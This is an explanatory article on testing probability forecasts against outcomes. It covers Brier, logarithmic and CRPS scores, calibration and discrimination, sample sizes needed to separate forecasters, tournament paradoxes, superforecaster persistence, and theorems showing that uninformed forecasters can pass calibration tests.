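# Testing forecasts against outcomes when the quantity is unpredictable

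## What does it mean to test a forecast against the outcome?

Outcome-based validation means judging forecasts by comparing them with what later happened. A forecaster states a probability for an event. Once the question resolves (its answer is known), a formula called a scoring rule turns the forecast and the answer into a number. People average these numbers to rank weather services, election models, forecasters on prediction platforms and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to verify weather forecasts, and proposed what is now called the Brier score.

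Many of the quantities people most want to forecast are chaotic, largely a matter of chance, or dependent on discoveries nobody has made yet. Outcomes will often make a good forecaster of these quantities look wrong and sometimes make a poor one look right, so it is unclear how much comparing forecasts with outcomes can establish.

### One forecast and one outcome

A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 70 percent and it does not happen. The chance of this result was 30 percent if the forecast was right, and 50 percent if the true probability was 50 percent. The miss is therefore evidence for 50 percent over 70 percent, but only by a ratio of five to three, which is far too little to choose between them. If the event had happened, it would have been evidence for 70 percent by seven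 to five, which is also too little.

The 2016 US presidential election is a real case of almost exactly this kind. Nate Silver had given Donald Trump about a 30 percent chance of winning. KDnuggets' *Predicting the President* (2020) quotes Silver defending his model as "a highly successful application of modeling" because other people were giving Trump no chance at all. The result supports that comparison, since Trump's victory favours a forecast of 30 percent over a forecast of 1 percent by thirty to one. But it also favours a forecast of 50 percent over Silver's, and a forecast of 90 percent still more, so it cannot show that 30 percent was right. A longer record would help, but presidential elections happen only every four years, and *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) describes evaluating calibration as one of the main difficulties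 of forecasting them.

Arguments about cases like this tend to run together three claims.

- The forecast was right. This means that 70 percent was the correct probability given the information obtainable at the time. The outcome is a yes or a no, and comparing 0.7 with 0 or 1 does not settle it.
- The forecaster has skill. This is a claim about an average over many questions, usually in comparison with some simple rule. Outcomes can support it, although the number needed grows quickly when chance decides most of the result.
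- The question is a good test. This is a claim about the question: its answer can be expected to separate people who know more from people who know less. The toss of a fair coin fails here, because the best-informed forecaster and the most ignorant one both say 50 percent.

The claims can be true or false in any combination. For example, a forecaster with a long, excellent record may have been badly wrong on a particular day, and a question that everyone got wrong may have been a good test or a worthless one.

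### Scoring rules

If f is the forecast probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the Brier score is (f − y)², and lower is better. The 70 percent forecast in the opening example scores 0.7² = 0.49 because the event did not happen. If it had happened, the score would have been 0.3² = 0.09. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are double those in use today.

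The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the miss at 70 percent scores −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and a hit would have scored 0.36. The penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0 percent to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which later forecasts cannot offset. Some authors reverse the sign and look for the highest score.

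For a quantity, such as a temperature or the number of months until a product appears, the forecaster supplies a whole distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where y is now the observed value and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. In effect it poses the yes-or-no question "will the quantity be at most x?" for every threshold x, takes the Brier score of each answer, and adds them up. The result is in the units of the quantity itself. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly between 0 and 10 months and the answer is 5, the CRPS is 0.83 months. For a forecaster who names a single value it is simply the absolute error, so that "7 months" would score 2.

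Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, into reporting something other than what they believed. The modern name for this property is propriety. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. All three scores above are strictly proper, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the event has true probability q, the expected score is

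E[(f − y)²] = q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = f² − 2fq + q

= (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (f − q)² is error, and it is zero only when f = q. The term q(1 − q) is noise, and no forecaster can remove it because it does not depend on f.

The sizes of the two terms explain most of the difficulty in testing forecasts of unpredictable quantities. If q = 0.7, a forecaster who says 70 percent expects a score of 0.21, all of it noise. One who says 60 percent expects 0.22, and one who says 90 percent expects 0.25. An error of ten percentage points therefore adds an average of 0.01 to the score, while the perfect forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

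Some other scores look just as reasonable but are not proper. Kolassa's example, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, is the absolute error |f − y|. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 70 percent has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100 percent has one of 0.30, so the score rewards exaggeration. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50 percent, has a milder flaw. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), it is proper but not strictly proper. Honesty does not worsen a forecaster's expected score, but forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent score the same.

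Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected value of any proper score, including the Brier score, splits into error and noise. The error is a divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and the noise is an entropy, which depends only on the truth. If q is known, the noise can be subtracted. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) call the remainder the excess score, which is the expected loss of a forecast minus the expected loss of the true probability. For the Brier score it is (f − q)². They can compute it because they run their simulated worlds a thousand times from the same starting point. The real world, as they note, has only one timeline, so an evaluator there sees y but never q.

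The "true probability" q in the identity above is best read as the probability that makes full use of the information obtainable when the forecast was made, and q(1 − q) as the uncertainty left for anyone with that information. For example, once the votes in an election are in the box, the result is settled, and somebody who could read every ballot would give it a probability of 0 or 1. Better information changes q and usually reduces the noise. Where no better information exists, a forecast of 50 percent may be the best there is. Andrew Gelman's blog post *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) makes this point against critics of the 2024 election forecasts, noting that a bookmaker who offers even odds on two well-matched teams is still doing the job, as is a weather service that announces a 50 percent chance of rain.

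### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A good average score can be weak evidence of skill. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States, and he claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6 percent over the first three months. A critic replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2 percent accurate. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, retells the episode as a standard lesson in forecast verification.

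A forecaster's skill has to be measured against the base rate, which is how often events of that kind occur. Forecasting the base rate every time requires no insight into the single case, and meteorologists call such a forecast climatology. With the Brier score, the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to the average score from forecasting the base rate. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the base rate's score gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Brier's paper gives a real example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On today's scale, the forecaster averaged 0.095 and a constant forecast of 30 percent would have averaged 0.21, so the skill score is about 0.55.

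Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), showed how to split an average Brier score into components. The table has ten invented forecasts of rain, five at 20 percent and five at 80 percent.

| Forecast | Number of days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Sum of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.40 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.20 |

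The average score is 0.22. Murphy's formula is

average Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency observed when the forecaster gave it. It measures failures of calibration, so zero is best. Here it is ½(0.2 − 0.2)² + ½(0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.02, all from days when the forecaster said 80 percent and should have said 60. Resolution is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the overall base rate. It measures discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Here it is ½(0.2 − 0.4)² + ½(0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

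Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a simpler way to calculate the same three numbers. The method scores the forecasts as issued (0.22), the same forecasts with 80 percent replaced by the observed 60 (0.20), and the constant base rate (0.24). Reliability is the difference between the issued and corrected forecasts' scores (0.02), and resolution is the difference between the base rate's score and the corrected forecasts' score (0.04). This forecaster distinguished wet days from dry ones well enough to improve on the base rate by 0.04, but lost half of that improvement through overconfidence. The same subtraction works for any score. Jochen Bröcker had already proved, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), that every proper score can be decomposed in this way.

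For real forecasts, the terms are often of similar size. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 only the text of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to a search engine. On questions that resolved after its training data ended, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 0.193, which is 0.012 for miscalibration, minus 0.034 for discrimination, plus 0.215 for uncertainty. The model was fairly well calibrated but only slightly able to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, so its score was just 0.022 lower than it would have been had it always forecast the base rate.

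The third term's name is misleading, because the term is only the loss of a forecaster who knows the base rate and nothing else. Murphy described it as uncertainty inherent in the events, and Li and colleagues call it irreducible, but a forecaster who foresaw all four wet days in the table would have a resolution of 0.24 and a score of zero, with the uncertainty term unchanged. The noise q(1 − q) is part of the uncertainty term, but the decomposition does not show how large a part. Low resolution may mean that the forecaster missed what could have been known, or that there was nothing to know.

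Calibration by itself is an even poorer guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and 100 questions of the form "Will Cardinal X become Pope?" One forecaster gives every cardinal 1 percent. Exactly one of the hundred becomes Pope, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster, who knows something about the Church, gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners and about 0.5 percent to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners becomes Pope, so the 10 percent forecasts come true 20 percent of the time and the 0.5 percent forecasts never do. The better-informed forecaster therefore scores much worse on calibration.

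The proper scores correctly rank the informed forecast above the uniform one. The average Brier score is 0.0099 for the uniform forecast and 0.0085 for the informed one, and the logarithmic scores are 0.056 and 0.032. In Murphy's terms, miscalibration adds 0.0005 to the informed forecaster's Brier score and discrimination subtracts 0.0019, while both terms are zero for the uniform forecaster. The example also depends on the questions being linked. Because a conclave elects only one man, the uniform forecaster could not have looked badly calibrated, and the group of five could only have shown a rate of 0 or 20 percent, never the 10 percent that the informed forecaster stated. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, because the most useful ones are near 0 and 100 percent. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,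 and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe the aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecast probabilities are.

A forecast's measured skill also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperature for the 27 years from 1983 to 2009, made one to three months ahead. Their resolution was 0.079 kelvin when the baseline was the long-run distribution of temperatures. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple statistical rule based on the previous summer's temperature already did better than that distribution. The forecasts' resolution was 0.043 kelvin when the rule was the baseline, so almost half of their apparent advantage had come from using a weak baseline. The same problem arises with any quantity that has a strong trend.

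The score also depends on the questions. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 for a 5 percent chance. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the even-chance ones averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the score on the even-chance ones from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, the better score. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations, since the comparison mixes how predictable the events were with how well the forecaster did. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions avoids that problem, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that if both are imperfect, the choice of scoring rule may still decide which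 of them does better, even with unlimited data.

A question is also a bad test if its recorded answer is unreliable. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent for questions that an AI search tool resolved. Suppose the tool gets 5 percent of answers backwards. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a 1 percent chance will get the best expected Brier score by saying 5.9 percent, so the scoring rule no longer encourages honest forecasts of the event.

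### Where unpredictability comes from

The noise term has several sources, and extra effort by forecasters does not affect them all in the same way. Each source affects some quantities that matter for AI.

- Chance: the result differs between repetitions that start alike. Examples are whether an AI agent succeeds on one attempt at a task it completes about half the time, and, for practical purposes, which party wins a close election and then sets AI policy.
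- Chaos: the behaviour is lawful, but small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The exact course of events in a large population of interacting AI agents is a plausible case, as are the weather patterns that AI models now forecast.
- Information nobody has: the fact exists, but no one has measured it. The abilities of a model that has finished training and that nobody has yet tested belong here.
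- Discoveries not yet made: to foresee the content of a new training method would be to invent it. Dates for AI systems that need such methods inherit the uncertainty.
- Forecasts that change the event: a warning of an AI accident may prompt the safeguards that prevent it, and a forecast of rapid progress may attract the money that speeds progress up.

More effort helps with only some of these. Testing the model supplies the missing information, but no amount of study improves on the true odds of a chance event. If a forecast changes the event, the identity for the expected score needs amending, because it holds only if q stays the same whatever the forecaster announces.

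Most questions about AI mix several sources of unpredictability. Paleka and colleagues mention one on Manifold Markets, where people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The answer depended on methods researchers had not yet found, on work inside companies that most bettors could not see, and on which six problems the organisers chose.

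## How much can outcomes reveal when chance decides most of the result?

A proper score stays proper however noisy the event is, because the noise term does not depend on the forecast. For the Brier score, this term is q(1 − q), where q is the event's true probability. But propriety concerns expected scores, and a tester has only a limited number of actual scores. The noisier the event, the more outcomes the tester needs before the better forecaster is likely to score better.

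### Two forecasters on the same questions

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities f₁ and f₂ for the same event, which has true probability q. The difference between their Brier scores is

D = (f₁ − y)² − (f₂ − y)² = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2y).

If D is positive, the first forecaster did worse. Only y is random, and its variance is q(1 − q), so

mean of D = (f₁ − q)² − (f₂ − q)²

variance of D = 4(f₁ − f₂)² q(1 − q).

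Suppose an event has a true probability of 50 percent, and one forecaster says 60 percent while a second says 50. The second forecaster's squared error is lower by 0.11 if the event does not happen and higher by 0.09 if it does. The second forecaster's average advantage is therefore 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as large.

Over n independent questions, the average advantage stays at 0.01, while the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.1/√n. Testers usually want no more than a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference between equally good forecasters, and at least an 80 percent chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real one. To meet both requirements, the advantage must be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average, which gives n = (2.8 × 0.1/0.01)², or about 780 questions.

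The same calculation works for any forecaster whose error is d when the rival states the true probability q. The rival's average advantage per question is d² and the standard deviation is 2d√(q(1 − q)), so the number of questions needed, n, is about 31q(1 − q)/d². Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed.

| True probability | Error of 20 points | Error of 10 points | Error of 5 points |
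|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 70% | 160 | 660 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 70 | 280 | 1,100 |

Two flawed forecasters can be easier to separate than a flawed one and a perfect one, because the Brier score penalizes large errors disproportionately. If the true probability is 50 percent, about 90 questions are enough to separate a forecaster who says 70 percent from one who says 60 percent. Forecasters who say 40 percent and 60 percent are equally wrong, so no number of questions will separate them.

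These numbers depend on both forecasters answering the same questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70 percent, and one forecaster says 70 and the other 80. If they answer separate sets of questions, luck no longer cancels out of the comparison, and each needs about 8,600 questions instead of 660. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a comparable example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems for language models. Two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the tester ignores that they were given the same problems, and by 8 points if the tester compares them problem by problem. Also averaging over many answers from each model lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps less in forecasting, because a tester can average away the variation in a model's repeated forecasts,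 but the event happens only once.

Even a few hundred questions can be too few to show which forecaster is better. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve language models on 334 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, asking each model every question five times. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135, o3-pro 0.139 and GPT-4.1 0.154 (lower is better), with standard errors of 0.010 to 0.014, so the order of the top three could easily be luck. The data also do not show whether the models or a group of experts did better. Lu concludes that the experts were far ahead, at 0.0225 against 0.135, but 0.0225 is their median score over the questions, while the figure for o3 appears to be an average. The experts averaged 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. On a second set of questions, they averaged 0.122 over 41 questions and o3-pro averaged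 0.131 over 130, a gap of less than a third of the experts' standard error.

### How often the worse forecaster wins

Lu warns about small question sets by citing a simulation in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24 percent of 50-question tournaments. The simulation comes from Nikos Bosse's 2023 essay for Metaculus, *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. Bosse drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and generated outcomes from them. The perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities, while the others reported them with random errors added to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Bosse scored everyone with the logarithmic score and repeated the simulation a thousand times.

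In Lu's "50 percent noise level", the losing forecaster's error had a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds. An error of that size turns a forecast of 50 percent into 38 or 62, and one of 90 percent into 85 or 94. The forecaster was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, much less than the label suggests. A forecaster with twice as much noise still beat the perfect one about 8 percent of the time.

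The result does not depend on the details of the simulation. A calculation like the one above, but for the logarithmic score, also gives 24 percent and implies that a tester would need about 800 questions for 80 percent power. A reader of *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* got similar numbers from the binomial distribution alone. If each event has a 45 percent chance, a forecaster who always says 55 percent beats one who always says 45 percent whenever more than half of the events happen. The probability of that is 24 percent with 51 questions and still 8 percent with 201.

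A difference too small to show up in 100 questions may not matter to somebody making a single decision. But an insurer who sets thousands of prices from the forecasts pays for a ten-point error every time, even if a tournament could not have detected it.

### Questions with a common cause

All of these numbers assume independent questions. If the score differences on any two questions have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent ones that would be equally informative, is therefore

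n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.05, 780 questions provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and so would a million. For example, a tester might ask whether each of 780 companies' shares will be higher in a month. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so a forecaster who says 60 percent for every company has made something closer to one forecast about the market than 780 separate forecasts.

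The effective number of questions depends on the forecasts as well as the events, so it can differ from one pair of forecasters to another. By the formula for D, the covariance of the score differences on two questions is the covariance of the outcomes multiplied by 4 and by the gap between the two forecasters on each question. If a forecaster is ten points too high on half the companies and ten points too low on the rest, a rise in the market helps their score on one half and hurts it on the other, and most of the shared luck cancels.

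More often, questions come in groups, such as ten about one election and ten about one war. If questions within a group have a correlation of 0.3 and the groups are independent, each question is worth 1/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 0.27, of an independent one, and the first example needs about 2,900 questions instead of 780. A tester gains far more from a question in a new group than from an eleventh question about the same war. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) ask for questions that are diverse as well as numerous. They note that earlier attempts to generate questions automatically relied on recurring sources of data, such as weather and share prices, which limited the variety of the questions.

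### When the base rate is the best forecast

In the extreme case, nobody can do better than the base rate. All competent forecasters then give the same probability, so D is zero on every question and they tie no matter how many outcomes are observed. The outcomes therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster who studied the subject for decades and found that nothing predicts the result from one who just looked up the base rate.

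Outcomes can still show that a forecaster is claiming insight that does not exist. Suppose the events are coin tosses and the forecaster says 90 percent or 10 percent at random. The expected Brier score is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent, and about 50 questions are enough to detect the difference. It takes about 200 questions if the forecasts are 70 or 30 percent, and about 780 if the overconfidence is mild, with forecasts of 60 or 40 percent.

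When a tournament has many contestants, an overconfident forecaster can win. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) considers 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50 percent. A perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25. A contestant who answers 40 or 60 percent at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and therefore a roughly 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If 300 people enter, with typical errors ranging from 0 to 30 percentage points, Aldous expects the winning total to be around 23, which the perfect forecaster can never reach. He would not be surprised if the winner were only the 100th or 200th most skilled contestant.

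Aldous then simulated a more realistic tournament, with true probabilities spread from 5 to 95 percent. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant scored better about three times in four when their typical error was five percentage points smaller. But with 300 contestants, the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. Their forecasts were all close to the truth and therefore to each other, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants scored worse on average, but their scores varied more, and there were enough of them that someone's errors happened to be mostly in the direction of the actual outcomes.

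The paradox weakened when Aldous made everyone less accurate. With typical errors from 15 to 45 points, the better contestants were more likely to win, though less reliably than one would expect. The model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent. As Aldous acknowledges, people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, so real contestants would produce a much narrower range of lucky mistakes. The simulation shows that winning a tournament can be poor evidence of being the best, but how poor it is in practice depends on real forecasters' errors, which nobody can observe directly.

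### Do the same people do well again?

One way to separate skill from luck without knowing the true probabilities is to check whether forecasters' rankings persist from year to year. If each forecaster's skill is constant and luck is independent across years, the correlation between two years' scores equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill.

The best-known data are from the Good Judgment Project, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and named the top 2 percent each year "superforecasters". AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, citing the book *Superforecasting* by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next. About 70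 percent of superforecasters kept their status. The simple interpretation is that skill accounted for about two thirds of the variation between forecasters.

Other figures are lower. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports how well forecasters' rankings lasted from one season to the next. Among people who stated probabilities, the correlation was 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Among people who traded in prediction markets and were ranked by their earnings, it was 0.25 and 0.18. These calculations leave out anyone promoted to superforecaster, which lowers the correlations because removing the best performers narrows the range of skill.

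Each season in those years had between 114 and 147 resolved questions. If the correlation for one season is 0.4, the standard formula for how reliability changes with test length (Spearman–Brown) implies that skill would account for 80 percent of the variation in scores after about six seasons' worth of questions, or nearly 800.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.74 between scores on two random halves of each forecaster's questions. The data came from 515 participants in the Good Judgment Project, with an average of only about 21 questions in each half. The correlation is higher than for a whole season, which is odd with so few questions. A likely reason is that a random split puts questions with a common cause in both halves, so some shared luck counts as skill. The two halves also come from the same period, when the forecaster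 was putting in the same amount of effort. In a later IARPA tournament, the correlation between scores on two sets of 94 questions was 0.36 for volunteers and 0.54 for people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Some of the persistence in forecasters' scores comes from diligence. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that scores for the last forecast a person made on each question were more consistent (0.83) than scores for the first (0.68), and suggest that this reflects how reliably people update. The project also placed superforecasters in teams with each other, so part of their later success came from being promoted rather than from talent.

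Still, luck cannot explain the whole record. Atanasov and colleagues found that in the fourth season, the superforecaster crowds' Brier scores were about 21 percent lower than those of crowds more than three times as large. Among those who stated probabilities in teams, calibration was almost the same for superforecasters and other forecasters, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from discrimination. That advantage could not have arisen if the base rate had been the best available forecast on most questions. The tournament was evidently good at finding a group with above-average skill, which is much easier than identifying the best individual.

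### Are unpredictable questions worthless?

Tetlock advises forecasters to skip "cloudlike" questions, on which, according to AI Impacts' summary, even sophisticated models can't beat random guessing. This is sensible advice about how forecasters should spend their time, but it may not be a reason for testers to drop such questions, even if insight can't improve scores on them.

Whether unpredictable questions harm the comparison depends on the forecasts. If both forecasters give the base rate, the difference in their scores on the question, D, is zero, so the question adds nothing to the difference in total scores or to its variance. But suppose one forecaster has an average advantage of 0.01 per question on 100 predictable questions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. That forecaster has an 84 percent chance of finishing ahead. If we add 100 coin tosses on which each forecaster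 independently says 40 or 60 percent at random, neither gains on average, but the added noise cuts the better forecaster's chance to 72 percent.

A tester could instead give more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe item-response models, a method from educational testing that estimates both each person's ability and how well each question discriminates between abilities. Thousands of pupils may answer the same exam question, and its correct answer is fixed, whereas a forecasting question has a single outcome that depends partly on chance and affects every forecaster's score. If an event with a 10 percent chance happens, people who gave it 10 percent score worse than those who overestimated it, and the model may rate a good question as a bad one.

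The best argument for keeping some unpredictable questions is that they test whether forecasters know the limits of their knowledge. Some evidence suggests that this ability goes with accuracy in general. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite work by Bennett and Steyvers in which people who declined to answer more impossible questions, such as ones about the symptoms of an invented disease, tended to make fewer errors on ordinary questions (a correlation of −0.46). However, that was a test of general knowledge, and the experimenters knew for certain which questions had no answer. People who write questions about elections or technology seldom know in advance which ones are unpredictable.

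The test also can't show who has insight. A few dozen questions are enough to expose a bluffer who makes bold forecasts on coin tosses, but a forecaster who gives the base rate every time passes without knowing anything else about the subject. To find out who has insight, a tester needs questions that knowledge beyond the base rate can help answer.

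## Can outcomes separate an informed forecaster from an ignorant one?

Even if a tester has plenty of such questions and can wait for any number of answers, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject may study the test and choose forecasts to pass it. Since the 1980s, statisticians and economists have asked whether outcomes can expose such a forecaster. They proved that a broad class of pass-or-fail tests cannot, though comparing the forecaster with an informed rival often can.

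### Calibration without knowledge

The theory began with calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory and who updates them by Bayes' rule, expects to be well calibrated. This expectation is justified for a genuine expert, whose probabilities are also the true ones, so the expert will pass a calibration test in the long run.

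According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), forecasters can always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without this feedback, they may need to regard the events as independent to expect calibration. For example, if an analyst gives each of 50 companies a 30 percent chance of failing because a recession may be coming, the share that fails may be far higher or lower than 30 percent, depending on whether the recession comes.

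Oakes (1985) showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence, which gave some reason to hope that only experts can be calibrated. Anyone who knows such a rule can work out each forecast in advance. Oakes described a process in which, whenever the rule's forecast is a, it rains with some probability f(a) different from a. A simpler example is weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Among days with the same forecast, the observed frequency of rain is then at least 50 percentage points away from that forecast.

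In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. A forecaster who knows nothing about the process can draw forecasts at random in a way that makes them almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes. The theorem assumes only that the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and that no outcome depends on the random draw used to forecast it. Outcomes may depend on the forecaster's method and on all earlier forecasts.

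Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof. It measures miscalibration over T days as

K = Σ (n_d / T) |r_d − d|

where n_d is the number of days on which the forecast was d, and r_d is the share of those days on which it rained. Hart treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster, who wants K to be small, and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. Each morning the forecaster works out the probability of rain and announces it, rounded to the nearest 10 percent. When the forecaster announces 70 percent, the true probability is between 65 and 75 percent. Over enough such days, the observed frequency should be between 60 and 80 percent, so the miscalibration is at most 10 points. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use.

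Surprisingly, the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that keeps the expected miscalibration within 10 points against every rainmaker, and it requires no knowledge of the weather. Having a good strategy against each rainmaker does not by itself guarantee one that works against all of them, just as every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. However, John von Neumann's minimax theorem does guarantee one in games with finitely many moves, provided that the players can randomise.

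Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected value of K down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough to bring it down to 1/10. An expert who rounds the true probabilities in the same way may need about as many days. Foster and Vohra had written their paper by 1991, but journals repeatedly rejected it on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

Their guarantee no longer holds if the forecaster must submit all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. If the average forecast in the batch is m, then K is 1 − m if every event happens and m if none does, and one of these must be at least 0.5.

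### What a calibrated forecaster can miss

Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated after any even number of outcomes, but has missed an obvious pattern. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, while someone who noticed the pattern would score 0.

Experts can also be calibrated while withholding most of what they know. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day has an 80 percent chance of having the same weather as the day before. It lists the weather for ten days, five of them wet, and three sets of forecasts. The table adds a constant forecast and the Brier scores to the paper's example.

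| Forecasts | Miscalibration (K) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Coarse: 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Extreme: 100% or 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Constant: 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The extreme forecaster fails the calibration test but has a better Brier score than two of the three who pass. The coarse forecaster knows the truthful probabilities and blurs them, as a financial analyst might do to sell a product that pays a commission. Jain and Perchet prove that, for a wide class of processes, a forecaster can blur the probabilities in any such way and still be calibrated, as long as the forecasts remain correct on average.

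### Stricter tests

A tester could catch the constant forecaster in the alternating sequence by checking calibration separately on odd and even days. Other researchers extended Foster and Vohra's result to tests that check many subsequences at once, and found that an ignorant forecaster can pass these too. But to pass the odd-and-even test on the alternating sequence, the forecaster has to forecast close to 0 percent on odd days and close to 100 percent on even days. These forecasts are useful, even though the forecaster started out ignorant and learned the pattern from the outcomes, so passing a stricter test can require useful forecasts.

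In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general theorem, which Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, restate. It makes three assumptions about the test:

- It ends after a fixed number of outcomes.
- It is prequential, meaning that the verdict depends only on the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, and not on what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
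- A forecaster who states the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the outcomes.

For any δ > 0, an ignorant forecaster then has a randomised strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every possible sequence. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. Since an expert who knows the process can pass, the theorem implies that some random mixture of theories passes whatever the process is.

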